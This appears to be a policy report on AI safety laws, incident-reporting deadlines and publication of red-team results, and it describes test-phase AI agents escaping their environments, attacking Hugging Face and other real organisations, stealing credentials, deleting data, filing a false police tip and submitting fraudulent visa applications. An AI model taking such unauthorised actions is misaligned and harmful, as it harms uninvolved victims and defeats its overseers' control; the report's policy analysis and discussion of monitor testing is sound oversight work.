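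| Maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A draft of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state, and its SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards by early October 2026, but doesn't name them. Standards for auditors would be useful in Illinois, where the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" even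 though auditing AI companies is still a new trade.

### Allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute about compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cyber risk. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the launch.

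OpenAI called this reading wrong but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), it pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks.

If the attorney general accused OpenAI of making a misleading statement about its compliance, the company could argue that it had read an unclear sentence in good faith. That defence would be weaker against a charge of failing to follow its framework, because SB 53 has no good-faith exception for that violation. A court would have to decide what the sentence meant. If the safety report changed the sentence's meaning instead of clarifying it, OpenAI may also have had to publish a modified framework and justify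 the change within 30 days.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, about GPT-6 Astra. It said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If OpenAI carried out the loss-of-control assessment under its framework, SB 53 required a summary by the launch. If the framework called for the assessment and OpenAI never carried it out, the company broke its duty to follow its own framework. If OpenAI made the commitment only elsewhere, such as in a blog post, SB 53 might not cover it unless the commitment was itself misleading.

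In February OpenAI published its interpretation, so outsiders could compare it with the framework and object. In September outsiders complained that a whole assessment was missing, which left them unable to judge its result. Neither complaint proves that OpenAI broke the law, but outsiders could make them only because SB 53 had made the framework public and binding.

The Midas Project can't take OpenAI to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Fines for several violations would add up, though.

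In a separate matter, OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. State officials warned in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. He said in the announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California's laws. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards.

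California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. Those grounds let the state challenge how OpenAI ran its tests without first proving that the company departed from its framework. The case may also bring out test records that SB 53 lets a company withhold, although a judge could seal the sensitive ones.

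### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to block state AI safety laws. He directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband funding. But an executive order can't override a state law. Congress would have to do that by passing a law, or a court would have to find the state law unconstitutional or in conflict with existing federal law.

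In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Bonta counts three federal attempts to prevent state regulation and opposed all of them. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law a year after that vote, he complained that Congress and the president were still unwilling to pass something similar, Capitol News Illinois reported. In September 2026 Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models.

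A federal law wouldn't necessarily replace every state duty. In Illinois, a company can comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has approved, but the standard must include independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Congress could still override that condition by saying so clearly.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company could therefore lawfully leave a result out of its Californian report if a binding federal testing agreement forbade publishing it. The 2024 agreements with the AI Safety Institute were non-binding memoranda and probably wouldn't qualify, but a contract under the White House's unpublished testing framework might.

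## Reporting harm caused during a test

Several tests in 2026 harmed companies and public agencies that had no part in them. The developer then has more than a score to report, because its model has attacked or misled someone who may not know it yet. The European Code, California and New York have set deadlines for reporting the most serious events to officials, but those rules fit the 2026 cases poorly.

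### When a result becomes an incident

An incident is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes real harm. If the harm was narrowly avoided, the incident is a near miss. A test result describes behaviour that affected nobody outside the test, however alarming the behaviour. To classify a case, one can ask whether the model acted on a person or system that hadn't agreed to take part, and then whether anyone came to harm.

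| Case | Acted on outsiders? | Harm | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra carries out a supply-chain attack in a full simulation | No | None | Result |
| Claude sends police a false tip about a murder, and their website marks it as spam | Yes | Narrowly avoided | Near miss |
| Claude publishes a booby-trapped software package, and 15 real systems run it | Yes | Stolen login details and access to a security company's systems | Incident with harm |
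| An Anthropic research model breaks into a real company's application, then stops when it finds evidence that the target is real | Yes | Unauthorised access | Incident with harm |

The research model's case isn't a near miss, because the model was already inside the company's application when it stopped.

The 20 visa applications that one of Anthropic's models submitted through the State Department's public website are harder to classify. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, staff had processed none of them and nobody had hacked the department's systems. On that account, the incident was a near miss. But a White House task force called it "unauthorized and fraudulent use", and each application would count as a harm if submitting a false one is harmful in itself.

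A model can cause an incident without escaping its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a cyber test in which UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

One event can also produce both an incident and a red-team result. After Mythos 5 published the booby-trapped package, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran several models through it. Anthropic (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those percentages are ordinary red-team results, and the company could publish them without exposing anyone the real attack had hurt.

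### Deadlines in Europe, California and New York

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
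| Who gets the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Covers unreleased models? | Unclear | Yes, once training passes 10^26 operations | Yes, on the same threshold |

The reporting deadlines run from when the company finds out, which may be months after the harm. Under the Code, the company must also send updates at least every four weeks while the problem lasts, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

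The American laws have short deadlines but narrow triggers. California requires a report on a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- somebody gets at the model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

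New York's final law largely follows California's definition. A model that breaks into a company and steals its data would usually trigger neither law, because nobody dies and the damage falls far short of $1 billion. The exception is deception of the developer, which doesn't require any harm.

Suppose the model in the hypothetical hacking test used its exploit on a real hospital's file server during one of its expert attempts, and the developer found out on 1 March 2027. If the model only copied files, the Code's deadline for a serious breach would be 6 March, and the developer would probably not report to New York or California. If the developer had lost control of the model and a patient died as a result, it would have to report to New York by 4 March, the AI Office by 11 March and California by 16 March. The European deadline would be earlier if the attack had also severely disrupted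 the hospital's operations, and California's would be earlier if other patients were still in danger.

In Europe, the main uncertainty is whether the rules cover unreleased models. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet signatories of the Code promise to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the European Commission's guidelines count from the start of its main training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that attack. California's law probably covers that model but not a break-in that injured nobody, which the Code does cover.

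None of these rules requires a developer to tell the victim or the public. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, but it will combine the figures and won't identify the companies.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

On 11 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, told law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

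OpenAI took several more days to realise that it had caused the attack. On the day of Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. By 19 July it had found a related attack on its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face for help in cancelling some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the realisation to that exchange. OpenAI told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

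Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the attack. OpenAI was slow to discover its part in the attack, but it told Hugging Face within a day of understanding what had happened. A law with a 72-hour deadline would therefore have changed almost nothing.

OpenAI did have earlier warnings, though. The Next Web reports that one of OpenAI's teams saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May, and that the evaluation continued after an alert in June. These near misses came about six weeks before the attack. If OpenAI had had to report them to an outside body, someone with no stake in finishing the evaluation could have asked why it was still running.

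A duty to report near misses would need a narrow definition of a near miss. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, its first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, which is too many for a regulator to use. The regulator could instead ask for cases where a model took an unauthorised action on a real system, or reached the internet when its developer believed it couldn't.

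Fortune (2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's announcement, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman was avoiding journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. Other AI executives were demanding more detail. The two companies should have disclosed the date, since it wouldn't have helped an attacker and other companies could have used it to search their own records for the same agents.

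On 26 August, 36 days after the announcement, OpenAI and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published fuller reports on the attack. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. In its report, OpenAI (2026) listed the key technical events and promised to centralise its response to incidents.

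### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic tried to contact all three victims on 27 July, reached two, and told the public on 30 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

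The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face could defend itself and warn others because it had seen the attack, but these two depended on Anthropic to tell them. Only six runs were involved, about one in 23,500, so Anthropic was unlikely to find them unless it reviewed nearly every run.

Anthropic's July post doesn't mention telling any government. The Code's five-day deadline, if it applied, would have run out on 29 July, the day before the post. Whether it applied depends on how serious the break-ins were and on how the rule treats a model that did harm during testing but was on the market when its developer found out. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as production models. The third was an internal model with no planned release.

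The July account was incomplete. The review had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The later account also reports that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July the company had written only that the model extracted login details and other information and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data.

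Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had apparently believed their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It blamed the weakness of its first analysis partly on its wish to disclose quickly.

The September account mentions a much larger search that found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". That wording did not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic reported several on 9 October.

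### The false tip and the visa applications

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and wrote that it might have information about a case. The police found the message in their spam and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to detectives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

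Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that Anthropic told the police it had discovered the tip on 28 September. The company notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the event, a delay the police called unacceptable. A rule requiring it to notify them within 24 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay only to 73 days.

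A model submitted one of the 20 visa applications in May and the other 19 in August. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. Its public report the next day described a model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form but submitted the real one, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The report didn't name the agency, and the public learned its identity from a State Department official. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

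| What happened | When | Developer knew | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face detected it; learned of OpenAI's role on 20 or 21 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two reached) | 30 July |
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks real targets | January | August | By September | September |
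| Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| A test model submits visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

A government was the victim in the last two cases, so telling the victim also meant telling a government. In the Hugging Face case, the victim was the first to tell law enforcement.

Most of the delay shown in the table came before the developer knew about the harm. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that delay, and it gives companies a reason to search their records less thoroughly. Lawmakers could also require developers to review the logs of risky tests within a set period, such as a week. Monitoring during the test would be better still, because it might prevent the harm.

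The UK government had the evidence of the incident in UK AISI's own test from the start, because UK AISI is part of the government. UK AISI reported the incident on 4 August. The deadlines in California, New York and the Code apply to developers, so when a state body runs the test, whether and when it warns anyone harmed depends on its own rules.

### The White House Accord

Washington's main response in September was another voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

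At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed that by the end of the year each would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for making sure that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones don't include a deadline for disclosing a false tip, although an auditor who reads test logs might find the next one sooner than Anthropic found the last one.

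### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, according to the Hindustan Times.

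Anthropic's October disclosure became its first case. Its leaders told the company to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to help repair any damage. They added that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional."

The statement has very little legal force. It cites no law and names no penalty, and Curi and colleagues found it unclear how officials would punish a company that didn't report. A task force can't create a legal duty by announcing one. Congress would have to pass a law, or an agency would have to issue a rule or order under an existing law, as Commerce did when it used the Defense Production Act to survey developers.

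The task force's own plans also suggest that the statement did not settle whether reporting is mandatory. Its charter reportedly proposes to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. MeriTalk (2026) reported that in mid-October Clayton gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, both Democrats, doubted that the task force would lead to lasting or concrete protections.

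Companies still have practical reasons to comply. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices and was already investigating the leading developers. The Commerce Department had also shown in June that it could use export controls to shut down a company's two best models in an evening.

The statement doesn't define "incident" or "immediately". Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it. Some of that delay was reasonable if Anthropic was checking what had happened, but checking one web form shouldn't take nine days.

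*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system that warns the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Its effect on red-teaming depends on which jailbreaks it covers. It would be a system for reporting incidents if it covered only jailbreaks that criminals have used, but if it also covered those found by a company's own red team, companies would have to send officials test results that they can now keep to themselves.

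The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, and its recommendations are due 120 days later, on 12 February 2027. They had not appeared by early December. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting, but they agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

### Telling the public now or later

The main reason to disclose quickly is that other people may be in danger without knowing it. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and six days later Anthropic was contacting victims of break-ins that nobody had noticed. If OpenAI had told only the government and Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked until much later. Public notice can also reach people the developer can't. Anthropic had failed to contact one of its three victims by the time it published, and a rule requiring every victim to finish repairs before publication would have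 kept the other companies waiting as well.

One reason to delay an announcement is that the victim may still be exposed. If the announcement names a company and describes how a model got in, others could try the same method. Some of the Claude models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, which a criminal could copy without an advanced model. The police may also want to investigate before a suspect is alerted, as Hugging Face could reasonably have expected when it reported an unknown attacker.

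Early accounts are also less accurate. Anthropic's first report omitted an incident and gave an explanation that the company later withdrew. Waiting until September would have avoided the correction, but it would also have delayed other developers in checking their own tests. A quick report could have described the models' actions without making claims about their beliefs.

An organisation harmed during a test needs the full record at once, including any stolen login details, because it can't repair damage it doesn't know about. Officials can get the same facts in confidence on the same day. Within a few days, the public can be told that a model broke into a real organisation during a test, along with the date, the model's name and the type of harm. The victim's name and the method of the break-in can wait until the damage is repaired.

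Anthropic came fairly close to this in July. It published six days after finding the break-ins and left out the victims' names. It also promised a lightly redacted transcript of the package attack but withheld other transcripts to protect the organisations involved. In October it withheld the names of most of the agencies too, though the State Department had little left to protect, since officials had processed none of the applications and the form was open to anyone.

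A delay for repairs also needs an end date, or a company could use a victim's unfinished repairs to keep an embarrassing incident secret indefinitely. Of the deadlines for disclosing software flaws, Project Zero's seven days for a flaw already under attack fits these cases best. If a victim needs more than a week, the developer can publish the basic facts and withhold the method.

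## The case for publication and the quality of what is published

Most red-team results harm nobody, so a developer has no victim to warn. It could give the results to officials in confidence and tell the public nothing. People who want it to publish them as well give four reasons:

1. Officials may lack the staff to understand the results, or the independence to act on them.
2. Outside experts find errors that the developer and the officials have missed.
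3. Customers and other developers need the findings to protect themselves.
4. Publicity makes developers fix faults that they would otherwise leave alone.

Each of the four reasons supports publication on its own, so a critic has to weaken all of them, but none supports publishing a working exploit.

### The four reasons and their critics

Officials may not make good use of the results they receive. CAISI, with its small budget and informal ties to the White House, might file a report without asking why the company assumed a small token budget when it set its danger threshold. Critics of publication can reply that the government should strengthen a weak regulator instead, because newspaper readers can't inspect a model or fine a company. That's true, but hiring experts takes years, and money doesn't make an office independent of the politicians above it. Publication at least lets legislators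 and journalists see a bad result that officials ignored.

To show the value of outside experts, McCaslin and colleagues point to industries where companies misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Regulators accepted Volkswagen's results until university researchers measured its cars on the road. A system card alone doesn't allow this kind of check, because it gives readers only the company's own account.

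METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had much better access. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 it reported similar results from OpenAI, where it had worked with Redwood Research. Reading published reports would not have revealed these weaknesses. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that companies often block safety research through their terms of service, or suspend researchers who report flaws. Publication is therefore worth less when a company doesn't also let outsiders test. Readers can still catch a verdict that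 the scores don't support, and publishing is far less of a burden on the company than giving out the model.

Customers have a more practical interest in publication. A hospital that lets an AI agent read its email needs to know how often a planted instruction can hijack the agent. The agent's developer could tell the hospital privately under a confidentiality agreement and warn other developers through an industry group, without informing attackers. That works for a hospital chain with lawyers, but a two-doctor clinic can't negotiate such an agreement, and a small developer outside the industry group wouldn't get the warning.

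Publicity gives a company a reason to fix a weakness before its customers read about it. It may also lead the company to fix only the weaknesses the press covers, or to run fewer tests that could go badly. There is now some evidence on which effect is larger.

### Whether companies respond

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard on 18 November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers then narrowed these down:

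| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about a named model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

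A company counts as not having responded if it quietly fixed a weakness, or if it announced a new filter without crediting the people who had shown it was necessary, so the 86% doesn't mean that companies ignored six findings out of seven. Companies have ordinary reasons for doing either, such as not wanting to draw attention to a weakness they have only partly fixed.

The study also can't show whether publicity works, because every finding in it was public. Measuring the effect would require knowing how often companies fix weaknesses that testers report privately. Publication would look very effective if that figure were 5%, but might even look harmful at 60%.

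Publication alone is not enough, because readers who learn of a serious weakness usually can't find out whether it still exists. The Belfer Center study compares AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for checking the repairs. As a modest first step, each system card could list the outside findings about the previous model and what the company did about each one.

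### Why a bare score misleads

Even a reader who gets a score may learn little from it. In the hypothetical hacking test, the model succeeded in 62 of 200 expert attempts. Suppose those successes came from 12 of the 20 tasks, and the developer then repeated the test twice, once without tools for running code and once with the safeguards on.

| What the developer counts | Tools | Safeguards | Result |
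|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | Yes | Off | 62 of 200 (31%) |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | Yes | Off | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Successful attempts | No | Off | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Successful attempts | Yes | On | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The developer could truthfully report any of these as the model's score on expert hacking tasks. If it reported 31% and a rival with an equally capable model reported 60%, a reader would think the rival's model was twice as dangerous.

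The right figure depends on the attacker. The 60% applies to somebody who can keep trying without getting caught, but if the network locks out intruders after one failure, the rate is closer to 31%. The 2% describes an ordinary customer's chances on launch day, before anybody finds a jailbreak, so the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safeguards.

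The format of the questions also matters. In spring 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as its older o1. The models had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier version had become too easy to separate the two. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after its report, but a reader who saw two scores of 59% would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

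### What system cards leave out

McCaslin and colleagues designed the STREAM reporting standard to get developers to publish the information readers need to interpret a score. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups. The groups cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with humans, and the conclusions.

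A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it and nothing otherwise. For instance, a developer earns half a point by explaining whether a score is strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must also state and briefly justify the score that would count as dangerous or safe, and disclose whether it chose that threshold before running the test. This disclosure is useful because a company that picks its threshold afterwards can set it just above the result.

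A company gets credit only for information in the report itself, not for details in other papers. It loses no points for withholding sensitive details if the report includes the outside confirmation that the standard recommends.

STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a clear description of a badly designed test can get full marks. Its first version covers only benchmarks and leaves out tests in which people improvise attacks.

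Three of the people who wrote STREAM applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. They counted 23 criteria, because some are alternatives (one set for human graders, another for automatic ones). OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one biology test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

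All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. No company printed a sample question, described in full how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or explained what evidence would change its conclusions. For example, Anthropic reported a score on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or detailed planning.

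Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When researchers added the experts' scores, the model beat them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That is much more worrying than a modest improvement over the last Gemini, although the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison overstates the model's relative performance.

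These reports came out before STREAM, and newer models have since replaced the three they cover. Today's system cards may therefore do better, but broader measures give only mixed support for this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly ranking, scores developers out of 100 on how open they are. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The fall may partly reflect the new questions and companies added to the index, so it doesn't show that the same companies became a third less open. The index also found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but give little detail on their methods, and that outsiders can rarely reproduce the results.

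The five ranked members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, finished in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain nothing from a very high one. If so, rankings can push the worst performers to improve but won't produce the reports that STREAM describes.

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices in general, praises Anthropic for solid tests of autonomous research and scheming. It also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear account of who decides. Without a numerical threshold, a reader can't tell from even a perfectly reported score whether the company should have launched the model.

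### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A report can also come too late to be useful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free to anyone on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no model card (Google's name for a system card) because the company considered the release "experimental". PauseAI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, so it is a party to the dispute.

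Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as breaking promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google then published a six-page card, which Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called "meager". Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments and that a fuller technical report would follow. STREAM graded the version dated 27 June, 94 days after the release.

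*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also said it had given UK AISI the model only after the March release.

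Google's explanation of who tested the model does not answer the lawmakers' complaint that the public had been using it for weeks before anyone outside the company could read the results. Google can reasonably argue that it did not break its promises, because neither set gives a deadline for publishing a model's test results. The "experimental" label is a much weaker defence, because it describes Google's plans for the product and does not make the model any harder for a criminal to misuse.

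California's SB 53 now sets such a deadline. A company could still make Google's argument under the law's exemption for development and evaluation, but it would have trouble convincing a court that free worldwide access was mainly an evaluation.

### A reviewer who reads the full report

A company that does not want to publish everything can let an independent reviewer read the full report and say publicly whether the company had good reasons for what it removed, so that the public does not have to rely on the company's word alone. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging safety research.

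| METR's review | What it saw in private | Redactions | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, an internal review, written answers and one employee interview | Justified on balance | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five removed passages, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | All five reasonable, though Anthropic could have published part of one | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found some of the reasoning weak |
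| May 2026, on automated research | A supplement on a staff survey and internal monitoring | None to review | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had redacted from the report and whether the stated reason fit. It also asked whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether METR's own disagreements with the report depended on anything the public couldn't see.

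METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is usefully specific about why Anthropic withheld passages from the report. Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public safety passage. It judged that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

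The private access also exposed mistakes. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on Claude's written reasoning. Pressure to make reasoning look good can make it a poor guide to what the model will do. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of its report. In a passage quoted in *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, Anthropic acknowledges that one problem became clear only because of METR's questions.

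In a staff survey, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of them believed this. Anthropic also reported in its public system card that five had first answered differently and changed their minds after it contacted them. Only METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had therefore counted a missing answer as a no, and expected the company to correct this.

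A bigger flaw in the survey was that its most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk was very low, but mainly because of METR's own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that little of this agreement was based on Anthropic's report.

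### What limits METR's independence

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read each of these reviews before publication. Anthropic made no changes in 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted information.

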